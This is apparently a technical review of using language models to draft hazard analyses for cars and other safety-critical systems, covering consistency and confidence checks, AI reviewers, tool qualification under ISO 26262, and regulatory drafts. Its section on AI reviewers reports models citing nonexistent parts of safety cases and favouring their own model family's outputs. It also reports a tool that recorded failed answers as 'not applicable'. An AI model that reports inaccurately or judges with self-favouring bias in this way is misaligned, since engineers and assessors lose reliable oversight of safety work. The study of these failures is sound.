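In *Assurance of AI Systems From a Dependability Perspective*, Bloomfield and Rushby (2024) point out that complex systems often fail because components that all meet their requirements interact in unexpected ways, and that the requirements themselves may be faulty. Their examples include the Boeing 737 crashes involving the MCAS flight-control software. Proving that each component meets its requirements would not reveal such failures.

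Bloomfield and Rushby recommend trusting an AI component in a working system as little as possible and guarding it with simpler, conventionally engineered components. The same principle suits AI-drafted analyses, where a tested ASIL lookup is a better guard than asking a model to check the result. But Bloomfield and Rushby note that this strategy needs well-defined requirements so that the guard can detect errors. Nobody can write such requirements in advance for a hazard that the analysis has missed.

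### Agreement across repeated answers

Asking a model the same question several times can expose a random guess, but it can miss an error the model makes consistently. If a model picks at random from ten equally plausible clause numbers, the chance that five answers all match is 0.1⁴, or 1 in 10,000. But if it gives the same wrong clause 95 percent of the time, the chance that all five answers give that clause is 0.95⁵, or about 77 percent.

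*Too Consistent to Detect* (2025) calls the second kind self-consistent errors. As models grew, inconsistent errors became much rarer, while self-consistent ones stayed as common or became more common. All four types of detection method in the study had difficulty detecting them. If newer models follow the same pattern, repeating a question will catch a shrinking share of the remaining errors. Adding evidence from a second model's internal state improved detection, because different models often make different self-consistent errors. Engineers may not have access to that internal state, however.

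Repeated answers can also share an omission. The three values for Inconel 690 differed by less than 2 percent, but none included a temperature. Lybeck and colleagues asked three times how stress affects how quickly control-room operators act. Every answer described stress as slowing operators down and left out that some kinds of acute stress speed people up and cause more errors, which could matter more for safety.

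The assistant did better when the researchers asked what most affects the stiffness of Inconel 690, correctly answering temperature. After getting a number from a model, an engineer may learn more by asking what the value depends on than by asking for it again.

Text-similarity scores can overstate agreement. Lybeck and colleagues used cosine similarity, which in its simplest form compares the words in two texts. They warn that "The story is about a dog" and "The story is not about a dog" score as very similar. Software should therefore compare the numbers and ratings in a hazard row directly.

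### Confidence thresholds

Another approach is to have the model decline to answer when it is unsure. Kalai and colleagues proposed stating a confidence threshold in the prompt, so that guessing below it lowers the expected score. Moon (2026), in *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance*, tested this in November on 12 versions of four open models with 3 to 8 billion parameters. Some prompts also told the model to reply only with its answer or "I abstain". The table gives the average share of questions on which the models abstained:

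| Stated threshold | Scoring rule alone | Scoring rule and "I abstain" instruction |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 24% | 93% |
| 75% | 20% | 91% |
| 90% | 19% | 92% |

The instruction had a large effect on how often the models abstained, and the threshold had almost none. Without the instruction, a stricter threshold even led to slightly fewer abstentions. Someone who saw only the 92 percent figure could easily conclude, wrongly, that the models were following the 90 percent threshold.

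Larger models may do somewhat better. In eight other open models with up to 32 billion parameters, raising the threshold from 50 to 90 percent changed abstention by −0.6 to +4.8 points when the prompt included the instruction. Moon also cites a test by Kalai and colleagues in which four leading models abstained more at higher thresholds. But at 75 and 90 percent, all four scored worse than if they had never answered.

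A company can instead apply the threshold outside the model. The software asks the model whether its answer is true and reads the probability the model assigns to "true". It then adjusts that probability using questions with known answers. If only 60 percent of the answers scored at 0.9 are correct, the software treats 0.9 as 0.6. It shows an answer only when the adjusted probability exceeds the threshold.

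When Moon adjusted the figures using the test questions' own answers, this filter let through 46 percent of answers at a threshold of 50 percent, and 71 percent of those answers were right. But when Moon adjusted the filter on one set of trivia questions and applied it to another at a threshold of 75 percent, it scored worse than never answering would have.

In *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?*, Terven, Córdova-Esparza and colleagues (October 2026) found a similar problem with a better filter. They trained a separate selector to predict whether answers from the model Qwen3-14B were correct, then compared it with the simpler filter at thresholds of 65 and 85 percent. On questions like those used in training, the selector raised the share of questions answered from 20.2 to 30.9 percent and cut the share of those answers that were wrong from 23.0 to 14.5 percent.

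The improvement only partly carried over to a second set of questions. At the 85 percent threshold, where one mistake cancels more than five correct answers, the selector answered 4.3 percent of these questions, and only about 66 percent of those answers were right.

Tuning a filter's threshold on general questions, or on another product line, gives little evidence that it will work for a new hazard analysis. The company needs trusted answers to similar engineering questions to check the filter against, and it should repeat the check when the type of system changes.

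### Why a confident, consistent error passes both checks

Suppose the row's C1 rating should be C2, but the model consistently underrates how hard this situation is to control. It answers C1 in all 20 repetitions, so the agreement check does not flag the rating. The adjusted confidence is 90 percent and the threshold is 85 percent, so the filter also accepts it.

Even if the confidence figure were perfectly calibrated, about ten of every 100 ratings with 90 percent confidence would be wrong, and their scores would look the same as those of the other 90. Both checks measure how the model behaves and add no information about the car, the road or the driver. Terven and colleagues also note that consistent, systematic errors can escape detection methods based on agreement.

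A company with enough past ratings can use them to correct the model's confidence. If its records show that the model's C1 ratings at pedestrian crossings are right only 60 percent of the time, the company can adjust the confidence for that situation and block the rating. This method relies on reference answers that experts have supplied for the ratings. It can't detect missing hazards, because the model's confidence in the hazards it listed doesn't indicate whether it left others out.

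Both checks still help engineers decide what to review first. They can start with the rows where answers disagree or confidence is low, as long as the remaining rows also get a proper review.

### AI reviewers

A language model can also review a finished document. *LLMs as Judges* tested this in November 2025 with GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, DeepSeek-R1 and Gemini 2.0 Flash, all now well behind the leading models. The tested models reviewed four published safety and security cases against four criteria, such as whether the argument is understandable and withstands criticism. Repeated runs with three kinds of prompt produced 960 reviews.

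Some of the models' comments were useful. DeepSeek-R1 flagged that the safety case for an infusion pump claimed overinfusion was mitigated without giving evidence, and it suggested adding test results. But the models sometimes referred to parts of a safety case that did not exist. They also failed to list all the duplicate identifiers when prompted to, a task that a few lines of code could do perfectly.

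The models' scores barely agreed with one another. The researchers measured agreement with kappa, where 1 means complete agreement and 0 means no more agreement than chance would produce. The values ranged from −0.16 to 0.15, even though the models' average scores looked similar. The researchers had no list of known flaws to compare the reviews against, so they had one assessor rate how informative, coherent and useful each review was. These ratings do not measure how many flaws the models missed.

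Engineers may also worry that a model will judge text from its own family too leniently. Awuni, Achenie and colleagues (2026), in *Who Judges Matters*, tested four families of open models, each of which judged pairs of answers from all four. A judge may prefer its own family's answers because they are better, so the researchers compared how different judges rated the same family's answers. Answers from Gemma models, for example, received 54.3 percent support from the Gemma judge and an average of 45.9 percent from the other three.

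Judges from all four model families favored text from their own family, by 3.4 to 8.4 percentage points. Familiarity may explain part of this preference, since text from a judge's own family was about twice as predictable to it per token. The order of the answers had a larger effect, with a swap reversing the verdict in 55.4 percent of cases.

Other evidence on whether model judges favour their own outputs is mixed. *Generating Constructive Feedback on Stories via Reinforcement Learning* (2026) found that a Gemma judge and a LLaMA judge slightly favoured their own families, by 3.8 and 2.6 points, but a Qwen judge was 2.8 points harsher on its own. In *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026), every medical judge ranked its own answers more favourably than outside judges did. Hiding the models' names removed only about 8 percent of the bias.

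In the one test on hazard analysis, Wu and colleagues had a Qwen judge and GPT-5.5 grade outputs from two Qwen models, then compared both sets of grades with experts' grades. The two judges' correlations with the experts were almost the same, differing by at most 0.027. But a correlation would not show whether a judge graded every Qwen output too generously.

Self-preference is a real but fairly small problem, and using a judge from another model family is a simple precaution. When a judge compares two drafts, the software should present them in both orders. Neither step removes the risk of common-cause error, because models from different families can still miss the same hazard.

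### Structured workflows

Several of these checks work better when software controls the analysis from the start. Fraunhofer IKS built a HARA assistant that divides the work into three phases:

1. The engineer writes a short description of the system. The tool derives requirements from it, and the engineer corrects them.
2. The tool proposes hazards from the corrected requirements, guided by hazard categories from safety standards. The engineer removes duplicates and irrelevant entries.
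3. The tool proposes values for severity, exposure, probability and avoidability of harm, then calculates an integrity level from them.

The early checkpoint matters because an error in the description would affect everything that follows. According to Fraunhofer IKS, a structured workflow of this kind took less expert effort than traditional workshops in a limited manufacturing example. However, its hazard list was less complete than the one experts made alone.

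*Who Analyses the Analyser?* (Tetteh, Shrestha and colleagues, 2026) describes an STPA tool in which ordinary code has more control. The model proposes the losses, hazards, controllers and commands. Code then creates an entry for each of four ways a command can be unsafe, such as the controller not giving it or giving it at the wrong time. For each entry, the model must describe an unsafe case or explain why none applies. The code also flags vague words like "adequate", checks cited standards against a list, and blocks the final PDF until someone fixes every error or records a reason for an exception.

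This prevents the model from silently skipping a type of unsafe command, but only for commands on its list. If the model omits the laptop that mechanics use to test the motor, the code will create no entries for it. One case per entry may also be too few. The 13 commands in the NHTSA study would produce 52 entries, but Becker and colleagues found 95 ways those commands could be unsafe.

A filled entry can also be misleading. When DeepSeek-V3 produced cut-off answers for eight entries, the tool recorded them as "not applicable" and kept a trace in its log. An engineer reading a hazard table could take that label to mean that no danger exists, so failed answers need a separate label.

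The researchers also applied STPA to the tool itself, looking for ways that the model, the automatic checks or the engineer could make an analysis unsafe, such as by sending out a report with unresolved errors. This led to eight rules for running the tool. When the tool later analysed its own design, all eight rules appeared in the combined output of two strong Claude models, and three appeared in the output of a weaker pair.

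This is weaker evidence than it seems, because the prompt already contained the rules and a keyword search was used to check whether the analysis mentioned them. The weaker pair mentioned six rules when the prompt contained none. An AI judge and the keyword search agreed only moderately (kappa = 0.39).

In a separate, more convincing test, Tetteh and colleagues wrote 20 requests designed to provoke errors such as invented citations or overconfidence. Adding 21 specific rules for safety analysis to the prompt raised the average score from 1.03 to 1.85 out of 2, while adding a general list of good principles had almost no effect. The researchers used their own scoring guide, and no practising safety engineers have independently scored the results.

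*From Safety Documentation to Safety Knowledge Support* (Gangopadhyay, Adler and colleagues, 2026) proposes a framework for medical devices that stores each AI-drafted statement with its evidence, source and version, assumptions, warnings, reviewer's decision and later changes. The paper also reviews 90 studies of language models in safety engineering, of which 38 relied mainly on prompting and 15 mainly on document retrieval.

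In the motor example, an entry would link the 200-millisecond claim to a particular version of clause 4.2 and record the assumption that detection takes no time. A reviewer could then challenge that assumption. If someone later changed the clause, the software could find every entry that depended on it.

The framework also checks for duplicates, weak sources and disagreement between models before an expert sees the draft. Gangopadhyay and colleagues write that these checks "cannot prove correctness". They plan to compare the full framework with plain prompting and with retrieval alone, but have not yet published results. Their measures include the share of expert-identified items that each method finds, the share of unsupported claims and the time experts spend reviewing.

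### Which checks cover which errors

No study has measured every combination of error and check, so the grades in the table are estimates. The checks offer some protection against a wrong controllability class, because code can calculate how much time a driver has to react and a citation check can confirm the facts behind the rating. They offer the least protection against a hazard missing from the list. Merging repeated answers may recover a hazard that the model missed by chance, and an AI reviewer may suggest another, but nothing in the draft shows where a hazard is missing.

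| Error | Citation check | Ordinary code | Solver or proof checker | Repetition and confidence | AI reviewer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Invented clause | Strong | Strong | None | Partial | Partial |
| Real clause, overstated claim | Partial | None | None | Weak | Partial |
| Arithmetic or unit error | None | Strong | Strong | Partial | Partial |
| Wrong input to a correct calculation | Partial | Partial | None | Weak | Partial |
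| Wrong cause | Partial | None | Strong if the formulas match the design | Weak | Partial |
| Wrong controllability class | Partial | Partial | None | Weak | Weak |
| Skipped entry for a listed command | None | Strong | None | Weak | Partial |
| Hazard missing from the list | None | None | None | Weak | Weak |

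## Rules for approving and documenting the use of a model

No technical check reliably finds a hazard that is missing from a list, so a company has to decide in advance which tasks it will give to a model and which its engineers must do themselves. It also has to keep enough records that an independent assessor, who examines the safety work from outside the project, can see how people used the model.

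### Classifying uses by autonomy and impact

Otten, Reis and colleagues (2026), in *Generative AI in Systems Engineering*, proposed the LLM Risk Assessment Framework in February 2026. It rates each use of a model on two scales. The first is autonomy:

- **Level 0, assisted:** the model improves material that the user supplies and decides nothing.
- **Level 1, guided:** the model proposes ideas of its own, and the user approves each one.
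- **Level 2, supervised:** the model does a whole task, such as writing a set of requirements, while a person monitors it.
- **Level 3, fully automated:** people use the output without checking it.

The second scale is impact. It is low if an error would be minor or reversible, medium if the error could spread into later work, and high if the output directly influences the design, its behaviour or its compliance with the rules. Together, the two ratings give one of four risk classes, from minimal to high. Two tasks from a car project show how this works:

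| | Formatting a report | Proposing a risk rating |
|---|---|---|
| Autonomy | Level 0 | Level 1, if an engineer approves each rating |
| Impact | Low | High, because the ASIL decides which safety requirements apply |
| Risk class | Minimal | Probably medium |
| Controls | Normal quality management and a plausibility check | Validation before use, an explanation of each output, and human confirmation |

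The second result depends heavily on how the team rates the impact. Otten and colleagues rate a tool that checks requirements and suggests better wording as low risk and medium impact, because a changed requirement affects later decisions. A team that wanted quick approval could describe the use of a model to rate risks in the same way. That use would then count as low risk, for which the framework recommends monitoring but not validation before use. Someone outside the project should therefore set the impact level.

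The autonomy level can also be misleading, because people miss errors when they check a tool's output. Otten and colleagues argue that because the user approves every change to a requirement, "potential deviations are detected immediately", but the online workers who checked greenhouse gas figures caught only 31 percent of the errors that broke a rule. If the tool misses a contradiction between two requirements, it suggests no change, so the user has nothing to approve.

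Another of the framework's examples, a model that tells people without legal training whether a law applies to them, suggests a stricter reading. The framework puts this use at level 3 because nobody who could spot a mistake checks the answer. An engineer who approves controllability ratings without working them out is in much the same position as those people, even if the company's procedure describes the use as level 1.

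Thomas and Wagner add a third scale, artifact observability, which presumably refers to how easily people can inspect what the model produced. This would separate generated code, which a team can run against tests, from a hazard list, which a team cannot test for missing entries. The other scales treat these two uses alike. Thomas and Wagner also compare the safeguards for each kind of use with those engineers already apply to conventional automation, and warn about unwarranted rejection of models as well as over-reliance. Overly strict rules reduce safety if engineers give up a tool that would have suggested a real hazard, or use it privately and leave no record.

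Otten and colleagues acknowledge that their framework does not measure how well a model performs a task. To measure that, a company needs something closer to tool qualification.

### Tool qualification in ISO 26262

Engineers relied on software tools long before language models, and a faulty compiler or test program can put an error into a car or hide one. Part 8 of ISO 26262 therefore has a clause on confidence in software tools. Tudoor's *Tool management for compliance* describes it as classifying the tool, then qualifying it if the classification requires that.

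Classification starts with *tool impact*. The team asks whether a malfunction of the tool could introduce an error into a safety-related product or fail to detect one. If it could, the team estimates *tool error detection*, which is how likely the rest of the process is to prevent or catch the tool's errors. The two answers give a tool confidence level, or TCL:

| Could the tool introduce or miss an error? | Confidence that the process would prevent or catch it | Level | Qualification |
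|---|---|---|---|
| No | Not needed | TCL1 | None |
| Yes | High | TCL1 | None |
| Yes | Medium | TCL2 | Required |
| Yes | Low or unknown | TCL3 | Required, with the strictest recommendations |

A higher level means that the team needs more evidence about the tool. It does not mean that the tool is more trustworthy.

The standard lists four ways to qualify a tool: experience from earlier use, an assessment of how the supplier developed it, validation by testing, and development under a safety standard. For TCL3 tools on ASIL D work, it recommends the last two most strongly.

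A model that drafts a HARA for the electric car's drive motor could introduce an error by rating controllability C1 instead of C3, or miss one by leaving out faults during towing. The answer to the first question is therefore yes.

The answer to the second question depends on how people check the model's output. If an engineer only reads the draft, the team can hardly claim high confidence that errors will be caught. In Biro's study, physicians missed two-thirds of the errors planted in AI-drafted messages, and hazards omitted from a draft are probably harder to notice. In that case, the model should be classified as TCL3. *Organization of machine learning based product development as per ISO 26262* (2019), which predates today's language models, similarly warned that errors in machine-learning tools are hard to detect by other means, so several of these tools might need TCL2 or TCL3.

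If an engineer completes a separate hazard analysis and risk assessment (HARA) and then compares it with the model's, the team has a much better case for tool confidence level 1 (TCL1), which requires no tool qualification. The same model could therefore need full qualification in one department and none in another where engineers make this comparison. But the department that makes the comparison saves little time by using the model, because its engineers still do the whole analysis.

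Qualification is also circular here, because how strictly a team must qualify a tool depends on the product's ASIL, which the tool helps to set. A model that wrongly rated every hazard QM would seem to need no qualification. A cautious team would assume ASIL D from the start.

### Changing versions and varying outputs

Validating a conventional tool can be fairly simple. *Formal Verification of a Fail-Operational Automotive Driving System* (2021) describes qualifying a verification tool with a set of test cases. A subset of all possible cases was enough because the aim was to show that the tool was accurate. This is reasonable for a program that follows fixed rules, because a correct result on one case is good evidence about similar cases, and repeating a case will give the same result.

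A language model can pass a test on a hazard and still rate that hazard wrongly in the real project. If it rates the hazard wrongly in 10 percent of runs, it has a 90 percent chance of passing a test that asks once, and a 59 percent chance of passing one that asks five times and requires every answer to be correct.

The team can still estimate an error rate over many cases. If the model rates 299 randomly chosen hazards without a false QM, the team can be 95 percent confident that the model's rate of false QMs on similar hazards is below 1 percent. Showing that the rate is below 5 percent takes 59 hazards. Current models may fail even the 59-hazard test. In SAFARI, models that answered directly gave a false QM to 14.9 percent of the cases that experts had rated A, B or C. ISO 26262 sets no acceptable error rate for a tool, so the team has to choose one and justify it.

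Under ISO 26262, experience from earlier use counts only for the version that the company used, but a supplier may replace a hosted model several times a year. Three years of good results with earlier versions would then not count for the current one under that method.

Repeating the validation takes less work than doing it the first time. Most of the work is getting experts to agree on the 299 reference ratings, and the team can reuse these for the next version. Software can run the cases overnight and compare the classes. The team has to keep the reference cases out of its prompts and training data, or the model could copy the answers. Hazard lists take more work to retest because someone has to judge whether each new entry is real.

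### What official bodies say

Rules for AI inside a product differ from rules for AI that helps people design it, and regulators have concentrated on the first kind. A camera system that recognises pedestrians can cause a crash directly, whereas a model that drafts a hazard table can cause one only through the engineers who use the table.

NASA's *Artificial Intelligence And Software Assurance*, a topic in the agency's software engineering handbook, covers AI in software systems and in "decision workflows". Until NASA's policy changes, it recommends limiting AI to uses that are not safety-critical unless the appropriate authority has approved a documented AI safety case and risk controls. It also allows projects to use AI as safety-critical code if they vet the plan for developing, training and testing it. It doesn't state whether drafting a hazard analysis counts as safety-critical, but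 a cautious project team would assume that it does.

EASA, the European aviation regulator, issued Notice of Proposed Amendment (NPA) 2025-07 on 10 November 2025. EASA describes it as a set of detailed specifications for trustworthy AI, written in response to the EU's AI Act. AIN's *EASA Opens First Artificial Intelligence Consultation* (2025) reported that a second proposal would follow in 2026 to build the general framework into the rules for each area of aviation. That work was still going on in September 2026, according to AVweb's *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit*.

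The second document is Proposed Issue 03 of EASA's concept paper on AI, published on 3 June 2026 and open for comment until 12 August (EASA, 2026). It extends the agency's guidance to more AI techniques and to operations where the human user may not be present. Both documents were still proposals in September.

Neither the rulemaking nor the concept paper is mainly about engineers' tools. A slide in *EASA Artificial Intelligence (AI) Roadmap* (Waller) shows "AI-based tools" as a third strand of work. EASA's clearest statement on tools is in a paper it presented to Asia-Pacific aviation authorities in September (EASA, 2026). The paper proposes that a tool may not need qualification if people fully and independently verify its output, but that if they rely on the output without such verification, they should qualify the tool to a level that matches the risk.

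This rule clearly distinguishes the two example tasks. A program can compare a report before and after formatting and flag every changed word or number, so the company can fully verify the output with almost no effort. Fully verifying a hazard list would mean repeating the analysis, and an engineer who has already read the draft can no longer do that independently.

The international standards bodies ISO and IEC are writing rules that would cover design tools directly. The scope of ISO/IEC TS 22440-1 includes the use of AI to "design, develop and verify safety-related functions", according to DIN's *Artificial intelligence*, the German project page for the document. Its Annex C covers the classification and qualification of AI-based tools. ELISA's *Facilitated feedback and discussion and comparison of markets views of AI-based tooling* (2026), a set of workshop slides, still listed the document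 as a draft in June. Voting on a committee draft of Part 3, which contains worked examples, closed on 11 April 2026, according to the project entry in ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence* series. The published predecessor, described in ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence* (2024), is a technical report that explains methods and risk factors but sets no requirements.

The railway industry has gone furthest in separating AI that runs on the railway from AI used in support tools. iTeh Standards' *Railway Applications* includes part of a draft amendment to EN 50716, the European standard for railway software. The amendment, which adds guidance but no new technical requirements, clarifies that the standard's table of techniques for software architecture, which covers AI, applies to functions that run on the railway and not directly to support tools. For tools whose models change over time, it advises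 companies to record the model and data versions and to consider keeping local copies so they can reproduce results later.

| Document | Latest published status | AI in the product | AI as a design tool |
|---|---|---|---|
| ISO 26262, Part 8 | In force | Not its subject | Covered as a software tool, without special rules for AI |
| ISO/PAS 8800 (cars) | Published 2024 | Covered | No specific guidance |
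| NASA handbook | Current recommendation | Covered | Partly covered |
| EASA NPA 2025-07 | Proposal | Covered | Separate strand of work |
| EASA concept paper, Issue 03 | Proposal; comments closed August 2026 | Covered | Separate strand of work |
| ISO/IEC TS 22440 | Draft | Covered | Covered, with an annex on tools |
| EN 50716 amendment (railways) | Draft; publication planned for April 2027 | Covered | Covered |

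The gap is widest for carmakers. ISO/PAS 8800 is their dedicated document on AI and safety, but it states that it gives no specific guidelines for software tools that use AI, as quoted in BSI's *Road vehicles safety and artificial intelligence*. A team that uses a model to draft a HARA therefore has to work from the general clause on software tools in ISO 26262.

### Analysing the engineer and the model together

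In *Exploring the Impact of Large Language Models on Safety-Critical Processes*, Zafar, Carella and Mata (2025) of the Fraunhofer Institute for Cognitive Systems applied STPA to the way engineers work with models. They identified risks from the tool's behaviour and from how people interact with it, and proposed validation practices and training for engineers. They note that nobody has yet tested how well these measures work in practice.

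A company can do a small version of this analysis for its own process. The engineer is the controller, and approving a hazard table is one of the engineer's commands. STPA asks how each command could be unsafe:

| How the command could be unsafe | Example | Possible rule |
|---|---|---|
| The engineer does not give it when needed | The engineer rejects a real hazard because it seems unlikely | A second engineer reviews rejections |
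| The engineer gives it when it is unsafe | The engineer approves a table from a model that never received the towing instructions | The approval form lists the documents the model received |
| The engineer gives it at the wrong time | The engineer approves the model's ratings before making any of their own | Software hides the draft until the engineer saves a list |
| The engineer stops too soon | The review ends at the last row, before any search for missing hazards | The schedule reserves time for that search |

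All four problems could occur with a model that works exactly as its supplier intended, so testing the model alone would not reveal them.

### Qualifying the workflow

Siddique argues that companies should qualify the whole workflow instead of the tool, because two FMEA tables can look identical even when one came from careful human analysis and the other from a model's list that an engineer lightly edited. Siddique criticises ISO 26262 and the draft Annex C for covering only whether the tool's output is correct and whether people can catch its errors. A plausible but incomplete hazard list does not count as a malfunction under current definitions, yet it can stop the reviewer from thinking of what is missing.

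The criticism is partly right. ISO 26262 does consider the workflow, because its second question covers the process around the tool. A company could also define "omits a hazard found in the reference analysis" as a malfunction. But the method treats the tool's errors and the reviewers' ability to catch them as separate. If reading the draft makes reviewers worse at finding omissions, as the competence shadow model assumes, a detection rate measured on people who had not seen a draft will be too high.

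Qualifying a workflow would take much more work than testing a tool. Suppose a hazard analysis and risk assessment (HARA) takes an engineer 40 hours alone, or 24 hours starting from a model's draft. Working alone first and then spending six hours on the model's additions takes 46 hours. Over ten projects, this safer order takes 220 hours more than reviewing drafts and 60 hours more than using no model.

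The company would also need evidence that the order makes a difference for its own staff. A trial with six engineers working alone for 40 hours each and six reviewing a draft for 24 hours each would take 384 hours. It could detect a large difference but would probably miss a small one, and the result might not hold after a major change of model or staff.

Workflow qualification can't fully replace tool tests, because a workflow that is safe with one model may not be safe with a worse one. Siddique's condition for letting the model draft first requires an estimate of how many hazards the model finds. Fraunhofer IKS lists the qualification and certification of AI-based tools among the open questions for its HARA assistant.

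A sensible compromise is to rerun the cheap automated tests for every new version of the model, and to run workflow trials only where an omission or a wrong judgement could go unnoticed, such as in hazard lists and risk ratings. For formatting, an automatic comparison of the old and new versions' output is enough.

### What an assessor needs to see

Siddique suggests that assessors ask three things: how people and the model divided each activity, whether the model was good enough for that arrangement, and where each safety claim came from. The finished hazard table answers none of them, so the team has to record the answers while it works:

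| Record | Example | What an assessor can check |
|---|---|---|
| Model version and settings | Exact version name, date, temperature and effort level | Whether the team tested this version |
| Prompts | The full text, including standing instructions and solved cases | Whether the prompt suggested an answer, such as "we think this is C2" |
| Sources | Controller specification, version 3, clause 4.2 | Whether the model had the right edition and all the operating modes |
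| Order of work | Engineer's list saved on 9 March; model's draft opened on 11 March | Whether the engineer's analysis was independent |
| Changes and rejections | Hazard 31 rejected because the design has no trailer socket | Whether the reason is true and still applies |
| Signatures | Who made each rating, who reviewed it and who approved this use of the model | Who can answer questions about it |

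The record of rejections has two uses. First, it lets engineers revisit rejected hazards when the design changes. A hazard that an engineer correctly rejected in March may become real in June, when the design gains a trailer socket. Second, the number of rejections helps show whether the review was thorough. If tests show that about 10 percent of a model's ratings are wrong, and the errors are independent, the chance that all 40 ratings in a table are correct is only about 1.5 percent. A reviewer who approves all 40 has therefore probably missed an error. NASA's handbook also advises projects to measure how often people override the AI and how long they spend on the task.

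Version records matter most when someone discovers a fault later. If a team learns that one version tends to underrate hazards on wet roads, it can find every rating that version proposed and review those first. Without the records, it would have to review the ratings from all versions. The team should also save the model's original answer, because a new run may give a different one. Any explanation in that answer belongs in the record as part of the output, but it is not reliable evidence of how the model reached the rating.

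Otten and colleagues warn that authorship and accountability become hard to trace once people can't distinguish a model's text from a colleague's. A signature under the whole document does little to solve this, because it could mean that the engineer analysed every hazard or only read the table. The form should have the engineer sign a specific statement, such as "I rated these 30 hazards before I saw the model's ratings, and I changed four afterwards for the reasons given." An engineer who has only read the table cannot honestly sign that, so the project manager will know that the independent analysis still has to be done.
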